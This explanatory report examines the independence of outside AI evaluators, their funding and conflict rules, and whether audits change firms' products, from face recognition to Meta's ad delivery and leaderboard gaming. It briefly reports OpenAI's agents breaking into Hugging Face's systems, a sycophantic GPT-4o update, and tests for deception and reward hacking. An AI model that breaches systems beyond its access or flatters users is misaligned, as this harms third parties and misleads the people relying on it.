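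Computing costs are a smaller obstacle for some studies than for others. Transluce ran 50,000 simulated conversations for its mental health evaluation. If each conversation in a study of that size used 150,000 tokens, including those for the simulated user and the automated judge, and a million tokens cost $4, the total would be $30,000. The token count and price are invented, but they suggest that a research grant could cover the computing. Paying engineers to build the test and clinicians to check it for a year would cost far more. Studying a large model's internal workings is harder to afford because the team must run the model on its own or borrowed hardware.

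Specialist non-profits can pay engineers more and publish faster than most universities. But they have no tuition fees or permanent posts to fall back on, so their independence depends even more on their donors.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's rules

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations that test AI systems. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the Forum published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025, which sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. The firm being tested must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest and publish a policy for handling them.

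In September 2026, after several leading AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, the Forum considered what such evaluators would need. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a firm with access close to that of its staff. This arrangement could solve the problem Wagner described, because someone working alongside a firm's researchers can find out what data exist. It also gives the firm more ways to influence the evaluator, such as choosing whom to admit and whom to invite back.

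AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out five conditions. Transluce soon had a chance to apply them. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement for Transluce staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in a test). The table compares the letter's conditions with the agreement's published terms.

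| The letter's condition | Terms of the OpenAI pilot |
|---|---|
| The firm does not own or govern the evaluator, and no payment depends on the findings | OpenAI pays Transluce nothing but covers the computing costs, and it must approve each member of staff |
| Several organisations with different expertise take part | Transluce's agreement covers only its own work, though OpenAI has announced other embedded assessors |
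| Evaluators publish their findings, with redactions only to protect certain critical interests | OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| The firm does not retaliate, and the evaluator's funding is secure | Transluce can take disputes to executives and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant more |

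The pilot therefore falls well short of the letter, particularly on access and publication. Transluce acknowledges this and has promised to report which requests OpenAI refuses. It can also say whether redactions affected its conclusions, and the board committee will receive the full report. These terms are better than no disclosure, but readers still won't know what an unpublished result about an internal model contains. Transluce presents the pilot as a first step and intends to negotiate broader access for a longer assessment in 2027.

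A firm that invites outsiders to investigate can set many of the terms. When outsiders investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the terms limited their time, questions, access and freedom to publish. Even an honest investigator could have missed the cause if it lay outside the agreed questions. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's frontier AI law, which covers only a narrow set of harms.

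### Where Transluce's money comes from

Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from employees of Anthropic and another 6% from employees of OpenAI, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It received nothing directly from AI developers. The donations came with no restrictions, and as of November 2026 Transluce had done no paid evaluations, though its policy allows them. Staff with a significant financial interest in a developer may not evaluate that developer's systems.

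Donations from employees give a company less control over an evaluator than a contract would, because the company can't cancel them. But many employees of AI firms own shares in them, so their wealth depends partly on the company's public image. If the Anthropic donors lost interest after a damaging report about Anthropic, Transluce could lose almost a third of its income. The same donors might also welcome a damaging report about its competitor OpenAI.

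Transluce's published findings show no obvious favouritism. Anthropic's older models did poorly in its mental health evaluation, as did OpenAI's and Google's. An evaluator biased towards Anthropic might not have published that result, but one result can't rule out a subtler influence on which subjects Transluce chooses.

The 38% figure also depends on Transluce's definition of a developer employee, which covers only donors who worked for the company when they gave the money. It would exclude a donor who had left OpenAI a month earlier and still held shares, or an investor who had never worked there. Still, few evaluators publish figures this detailed, and Transluce also published its definition, which allows critics to question it.

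### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Joe Bak-Coleman, a co-author of Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, has fiercely criticised these arrangements. Bak-Coleman (2026), *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a blog post from late November, criticises the whole network rather than any one evaluator. It describes wealthy people who invest in AI companies and fund charities, charities that support evaluators, and staff who move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if BP and Shell's investors funded the organisations that checked oil companies.

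The post's test for independence is whether a reasonable outsider would trust a result less after learning about these ties, regardless of individuals' intentions. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems and belongs to the Forum, uses a similar test in its own policy. An evaluator can fail this test without having done anything wrong, and the post doesn't identify an evaluation that the ties distorted. The test is hard to pass because almost everyone who understands these systems well has worked for an AI company, has taken money from someone connected to one, or hopes to use an AI company's models.

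People involved in the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman then examined its text for loopholes in a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), published on 3 December.

The most convincing objection is that the checklist covers only people who "simultaneously" work on the evaluation and for the company being tested or a direct competitor. It omits jobs that ended last month and offers for next month. Scientific journals usually cover a longer period, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that one author of Transluce's mental health report, which tested GPT-4o, had previously consulted for OpenAI. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while helping to assess it.

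AEF-1 is stricter than its checklist alone, because it also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. That duty would seem to cover someone negotiating a job with the company under assessment. Bak-Coleman took the METR example from METR's own disclosures, so the public did learn about that conflict. But a general duty relies on evaluators to recognise their own conflicts, and a specific question is harder to overlook. Adding a question about the past four years and any job discussions would take the Forum very little effort.

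Another objection is that AEF-1 forbids control by the company being tested but does not expressly forbid control by a competitor. OpenAI has chosen Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, as an embedded assessor, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control. Any bias from Anthropic's investment would also probably be towards harshness, which OpenAI could challenge, whereas nobody inside the arrangement has a reason to challenge leniency.

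Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing an evaluator. For example, Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in 2027, and OpenAI will decide whether to allow that after reading the first report. Transluce has disclosed this, but no disclosure rule could fully remove the incentive.

### Four ways to loosen the ties

Disclosure helps readers judge how much to trust an evaluation, but it doesn't make the evaluator more independent. Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator could do more, and the question is becoming more urgent. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. If each firm hires its own auditor, such laws could create a market like the one Gujarat used to have.

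A pooled industry fund would collect money from every large developer and let an independent body spend it, so no single firm could punish an evaluator by withdrawing payment. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one body to handle accreditation, funding and independence. A levy of only 0.1% on OpenAI's projected 2026 revenue would raise about $35 million, enough for roughly 700 tests on the scale of those in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

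A voluntary fund would be weaker, because the firms could threaten to withdraw together. If they sat on its board, they might also steer the money towards questions that none of them objects to. For example, all AI firms can agree to study whether models help terrorists, but they are less likely to pay for research on whether advertising makes chatbots harder to stop using.

Public grants avoid this problem and suit researchers who want to ask their own questions. But governments have interests too. A US agency that regards efforts to reduce bias as a threat to accuracy may be reluctant to fund fairness audits, and academics who rely on its grants may choose another subject. Grants are also slow, and a chatbot might go through several versions while a committee reads the application. Part of the money should therefore go to standing teams that can start work the day a product is released.

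Random assignment prevents a firm from choosing a lenient evaluator. It works best for routine audits in which several evaluators can run the same test. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but the Forum has only twelve members, and few of them could design a study of psychosis or hiring discrimination. For original research, it makes more sense to let the evaluator choose the question and the firm.

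Cooling-off periods could stop evaluators from assessing a recent employer, or from joining a firm for a year after assessing it. Only the second rule would cover the job offer in Bak-Coleman's METR example. Both would shrink an already small pool of experts. According to Bak-Coleman, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use a compromise for their medical guidelines, in which people with ties to a relevant company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An AI evaluator could similarly let a former OpenAI engineer explain how the company's systems work while colleagues without such ties write the conclusions.

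Gujarat checked its auditors with repeat readings, a step that none of these remedies includes. An AI regulator or a pooled fund could pay a second team to rerun a random fifth of each evaluator's tests. The second team would need access to the same version of the model, which firms often withdraw within months. Both teams might still make the same mistake about what to measure, but an evaluator who had softened a result would run a real risk of being caught.

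### Does embedded work leave fairness and well-being aside?

So far, the main plans for embedded evaluation focus on dangerous capabilities and models that deceive or disobey people. Transluce's pilot covers OpenAI's alignment tests. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with "systemic risk". For these models, the EU's code of practice deals mainly with catastrophic dangers.

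The method could be used more widely. The Forum's letter covers any significant incident of real-world harm, and its signatories include Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and Mitch Prinstein, who co-directs a university centre on technology and brain development. The letter says embedding complements broader access for independent researchers and does not replace it.

The damage is limited if embedded evaluators don't study fairness, because outside evaluators can measure many kinds of unequal treatment by sending a model enough queries. Auditing how employers use a model would require the employers' records, which evaluators would not get by working inside OpenAI.

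Losing access to firms would hurt research on well-being more. An embedded evaluator could ask a product team to add questions about loneliness to an A/B test, which no outsider with an ordinary account can do. But the Forum's condition on access lets firms withhold customers' sensitive data. This protects users' privacy, but it could also prevent evaluators from using conversation records to measure how often people become dependent on a chatbot, unless the firm agreed to release anonymised totals.

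Non-profits also have limited staff time. Each clinician or engineer they send to review a firm's alignment tests has six fewer weeks for other work, and donors worried about catastrophe may prefer that use of their time. Alignment reviews can overlap with that other work. Transluce's pilot covers manipulation, and its report may show whether OpenAI's tests would detect a chatbot that pleads with a lonely user to keep chatting.

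## Does outside evaluation change what firms do?

Several audits have preceded large improvements, but the firms often had other reasons to act at the time. An outside evaluator can't order a change, so a firm can accept an audit's findings and still leave its product as it is. A finding leads to change only if it persuades the firm or someone with power over the firm.

### Routes from a finding to a change

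Suppose a university team discovers that software for screening job applicants gives lower scores to people who write in a regional dialect. The finding could lead to a correction in six ways.

| Route | How it could work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Private disclosure | The vendor's engineers fix the fault before the team publishes | The vendor ignores the team or keeps asking for more time |
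| Publicity | A newspaper names the vendor, which acts to protect its reputation | Other vendors with the same fault do nothing |
| Customers | Employers demand a corrected version before they renew | The fault costs employers too little to bother |
| Lawsuits | Rejected applicants sue, and the vendor settles by changing the software | The case takes years and ends in weak terms |
| Regulators | An agency investigates and orders a correction | The law doesn't cover dialect, or the agency rarely checks, as in New York City |
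| Adoption of the metric | The vendor tests every new version for dialect bias | Engineers train the software to pass the test |

Outside evaluation can have its longest effect when a firm adopts the metric, because the firm keeps applying it after the evaluator has moved on. A successful metric can also redirect a whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the "deep learning revolution" to 2012, when a neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images.

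### The companies named in Gender Shades

The *Gender Shades* audit tested face classification software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. In December 2017 the auditors privately sent the three companies a version of the paper that named none of them, and in February 2018 they published the names. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after receiving the paper, and the other two did so after about 190 days.

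*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table shows the percentage-point gap in error rates between the groups each product classified worst and best.

| Company | In the first audit? | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
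| Kairos | No | Unknown | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 31.4 |

The three audited products clearly improved, and their overall error rates fell too, by 5.7 to 8.3 points. The comparison with Kairos and Amazon is weaker evidence that the audit was the cause, because nobody had tested their software in 2017. If Amazon's gap was 49 points then, it would have narrowed as much as IBM's. The companies also differed in ways besides whether they had been audited. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit.

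Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, but this group also had the most errors to remove, so the larger drop may not mean that the companies targeted the fault the audit had exposed. At Microsoft, the error rate fell by more than 90% both for darker-skinned women and overall, as it might have after any general upgrade. At IBM, it roughly halved for darker-skinned women but fell by nearly two-thirds overall.

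The best evidence that the audit had an effect is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. The companies may already have been working on an upgrade, but the audit probably made this fault a higher priority.

The audit's later influence is harder to isolate. Civil rights groups and members of Congress cited it when they challenged police use of face recognition. In June 2020 IBM left the market, Amazon paused sales to police for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would wait for a federal law. These announcements followed mass protests over racial equality, and the companies might have kept selling without that pressure. Once the protests had made the companies more receptive, critics could use the audit as specific evidence.

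IBM responded to outside evaluation by compiling a collection of faces from Flickr photographs to make its training data more diverse, but the people pictured had not agreed to be included.

### From Facebook's job and housing ads to a settlement

Academic audits contributed less directly to changes in how Facebook delivers ads. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race. According to the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), federal housing officials filed a complaint about Facebook's housing ads in August 2018 and a formal charge in March 2019. Ali and colleagues bought their own ads to isolate Facebook's role, but their study appeared in 2019, too late to have prompted the complaint. It showed that an ad's audience could be skewed even when the advertiser targeted everyone equally, which made it harder to blame advertisers alone.

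When Facebook settled a separate lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance in March 2019, it limited the targeting options for housing ads and modified a tool that finds people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. Researchers then audited the modified tool and found it was still biased. In the 2022 federal settlement, the company, by then called Meta, agreed to stop using the tool for housing ads. The sequence suggests the audit had some influence, though federal investigators may have reached the same conclusion on their own.

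Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It also had to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, which tries to make the people who see a housing ad resemble the people who could have seen it. The settlement measures the difference like this:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

A group's eligible share is its share of all ads, of any kind, that Meta recently showed to people who fit the advertiser's targeting. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but 60% of an ad's showings go to women, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%), or 10%. When the system detects a gap between actual and eligible shares, it raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users. Among ads shown at least 1,000 times, Meta had to keep the variance by sex within 10% for 91.7% of ads and the variance by estimated race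 within 10% for 81%.

### Did Meta's system work?

Imana, Shen and colleagues ran the first independent test of Meta's system for reducing discrimination in ad delivery, reported in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They bought 36 pairs of identical ads for golf, hair products, university courses and financial services, and labelled one ad in each pair as housing to switch the system on. Each ad had a budget of $20, so the advertising cost at most $1,440.

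The system reduced racial skew. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of them, it fell below 5%. Skew by sex was mostly small to begin with.

The researchers couldn't see the eligible shares Meta uses, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the system on. Those ads were therefore bound to look close to the target on average. But the system also changed the raw figures substantially. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience for the hair product ad without the system and 43–44% with it.

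Along with the improvement, the system reduced the number of people ads reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair product ad, fewer people in both groups saw the ad with the system on.

The settlement's metric doesn't measure this loss. It counts showings rather than people, so showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would produce a variance of zero. It also counts every ad equally, however many people see it. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% made up 79% of all showings. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet its target for race while leaving most showings uncorrected. Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta did so.

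In their tests, a simpler method generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. They divided each $20 budget equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a separate campaign for each group. Most advertisers don't know their audience's race, but Meta already estimates it. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), written for the advocacy group Upturn, recommends counting people reached, keeping advertisers' costs down and giving outsiders enough data to audit the system.

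The official reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, could not have found these problems. Meta paid it, with the government's consent, to check compliance every four months. Guidehouse recalculated the variance from totals that Meta supplied, but it ran no test ads and received no information on costs. The US Department of Justice's page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports by the end of 2024. All five could be correct without showing that fewer people were seeing the ads.

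### A legal duty and a voluntary promise

Meta promised in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) to extend the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement didn't cover. This allows an unusual comparison of the same firm's behavior with and without a legal duty. When Imana and colleagues reran the hair product ad labelled as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of the audience was Black, which is much closer to the result with no system than to the 43–44% for the housing label.

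The comparison used only one ad and three audiences for each label, and Meta may have had a technical reason for the difference. But the comparison suggests that the lawsuit accounted for most of the improvement. The researchers contributed a way to measure the skew and later showed what the settlement had missed.

The US Department of Justice expected court oversight to last until 27 June 2026. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a May study of skewed ad delivery, still described the system as active. In September, Meta still had a special category for housing ads, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies. The category's existence doesn't prove that the system behind it is still fully operating, but outsiders could check by repeating the paired-ad test.

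Lawsuits can also force much larger changes. In August 2026 Meta settled a case brought by US states over social media's harm to young people. *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) puts the payment at up to $17.1 billion. Meta agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and the option of a feed that isn't personalised. Researchers had tested alternatives to personalised feeds for years, but that doesn't show their experiments led Meta to agree to the feed option.

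### Have outside tests changed chatbots?

Changes to chatbots that clearly resulted from an outside test are harder to find. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because the fault was obvious to users, and a university team could hardly have designed a study in that time. Newer models respond much better to people in crisis, but lawsuits, press coverage, the firms' own work with clinicians and general progress in AI could all have contributed. Transluce's August 2026 evaluation documented this improvement after it had happened, so the evaluation can't have been the cause.

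Outside evaluators may have had more influence on what firms measure. OpenAI's September 2026 mental health benchmark may be one example. Outside tests had drawn attention to the subject, though OpenAI presented its benchmark partly as a correction to those tests' focus on emergencies. The benchmark will affect users only if a poor score can delay a release.

Tests that check a firm's promises, as CCDH's test of ChatGPT did, may be the most useful to regulators, because consumer law already covers false claims. In a lawsuit over an individual injury, the victim's own transcript is better evidence than a simulated conversation. An outside test could still help show that the fault was common, or that the firm knew about it and did nothing.

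Evaluators could measure their influence with an experiment. Suppose a team finds 40 minor faults in a chatbot, reports a random 20 to the developer and retests all 40 six months later. If the developer has fixed 14 of the reported faults and 6 of the unreported ones, the reports probably led to about 8 of the 14 fixes, since about 6 would have happened anyway. The estimate would be too low if fixing a reported fault also corrected some of the unreported ones. The method would be unethical for serious faults, which the team should report at once.

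### The rise and fall of transparency scores

Firms may respond to a public ranking even when nobody can compel them to. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scores how much developers disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products depend on. Its creators hoped the scores would encourage firms to disclose more. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

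Some of the first rise, which looks like a success for the index, may reflect better reporting to the researchers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own transparency reports and engaged with the researchers. The index may have persuaded these companies to disclose more, or companies that were already more open may have been more willing to take part.

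The fall is also hard to interpret because the creators had said from the start that they would adjust the indicators as the technology changed. A company might meet 58 of 100 indicators in one edition. If the next edition replaces 20 of those 58 with harder ones, and the company meets 2 of the new ones, its score falls to 40 even though it discloses as much as before. To tell how much of a fall comes from a harder test and how much from less disclosure, readers need scores on the indicators that stayed the same.

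Individual companies' results suggest that commercial incentives matter more than the ranking. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored highest in 2025, probably because business customers ask more questions. AI21 Labs, one of these companies, raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The researchers infer that these five want to avoid a low score but see little benefit in a high one. If so, a ranking may eliminate the worst secrecy without making the leading firms compete to be open.

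### How a published metric can fail

A firm can raise its score without improving its product. The best-known way is to train a model on the test questions or close imitations of them. No company had received the *Gender Shades* photographs before the follow-up, so none could have trained on that exact collection. But the paper explained how to rebuild the collection, and software that does well on these official portraits of politicians might still fail on ordinary snapshots.

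A firm can also choose the scoring rule. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the *Gender Shades* test, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

Choosing which version to submit is a subtler problem. On Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Arena's scores resemble Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons instead of half.

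Some of this gain can be luck. If a firm submits ten identical models and random variation in the votes typically moves each score by 15 points, the highest of the ten will be about 23 points too high on average. The study's experiments on the real leaderboard confirmed that submitting several versions could help even when the models were identical or nearly so.

Privately testing ten versions and releasing the best can be defended as ordinary product development if the versions really differ and users get the best one. That defense doesn't justify publishing a lucky score as if it were the firm's only attempt, or giving some companies more attempts than others.

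Finally, a firm may fix only what the metric covers. Meta's settlement concerned sex and race, so its system does not protect against skew by disability or national origin. Face recognition companies improved at classifying gender, but a 2019 federal test of 189 algorithms still found large racial disparities in matching one photograph to another, which an auditor repeating the original gender classification test would have missed.

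### Hidden questions, new questions and repeated audits

Keeping the questions secret prevents a firm from training on them, as long as they don't leak during testing. But readers must then trust the evaluator that holds them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of this arrangement. One of its examples is Scale AI, a private evaluator that may have customers among the companies it ranks. Secrecy also doesn't prevent selective submission, because a firm can get a lucky score on questions it has never seen.

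Regularly replacing a test's questions reduces the need to keep them secret and can reveal that a model was trained to do well on the old ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 92% of 400 published questions right but only 78% of 400 new ones. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, although it could be if each set had only 50 questions. But the new questions might be harder. To check, the evaluator can give both sets to an older model trained before the first set was published. If that model does equally well on both, the newer chatbot has probably learned the published questions.

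Constantly changing questions can still become predictable. Arena's users write their own questions, but *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that models can adapt to the formats and subjects popular there. Changing the questions also makes it harder to track progress over time, as the Transparency Index shows. A good compromise is to keep some hidden questions from year to year and replace the rest.

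Selective submission needs a different remedy. Leaderboard organisers can limit private attempts and publish every score. They can also retest the winning version with new votes. In the example with ten identical models, the 23-point advantage would disappear on average in the retest, while a real improvement would remain.

Repeated audits can reveal whether a fix has lasted, but only if the auditor collects fresh evidence. Guidehouse's regular reviews relied on Meta's figures, whereas Imana and colleagues could use an ordinary advertiser's account. Retesting through such accounts at unannounced times makes it much harder for a firm to behave well only during the audit. Adding a few new groups or tasks each time, without telling the firm which, would also give it a reason to look for faults nobody has measured yet.
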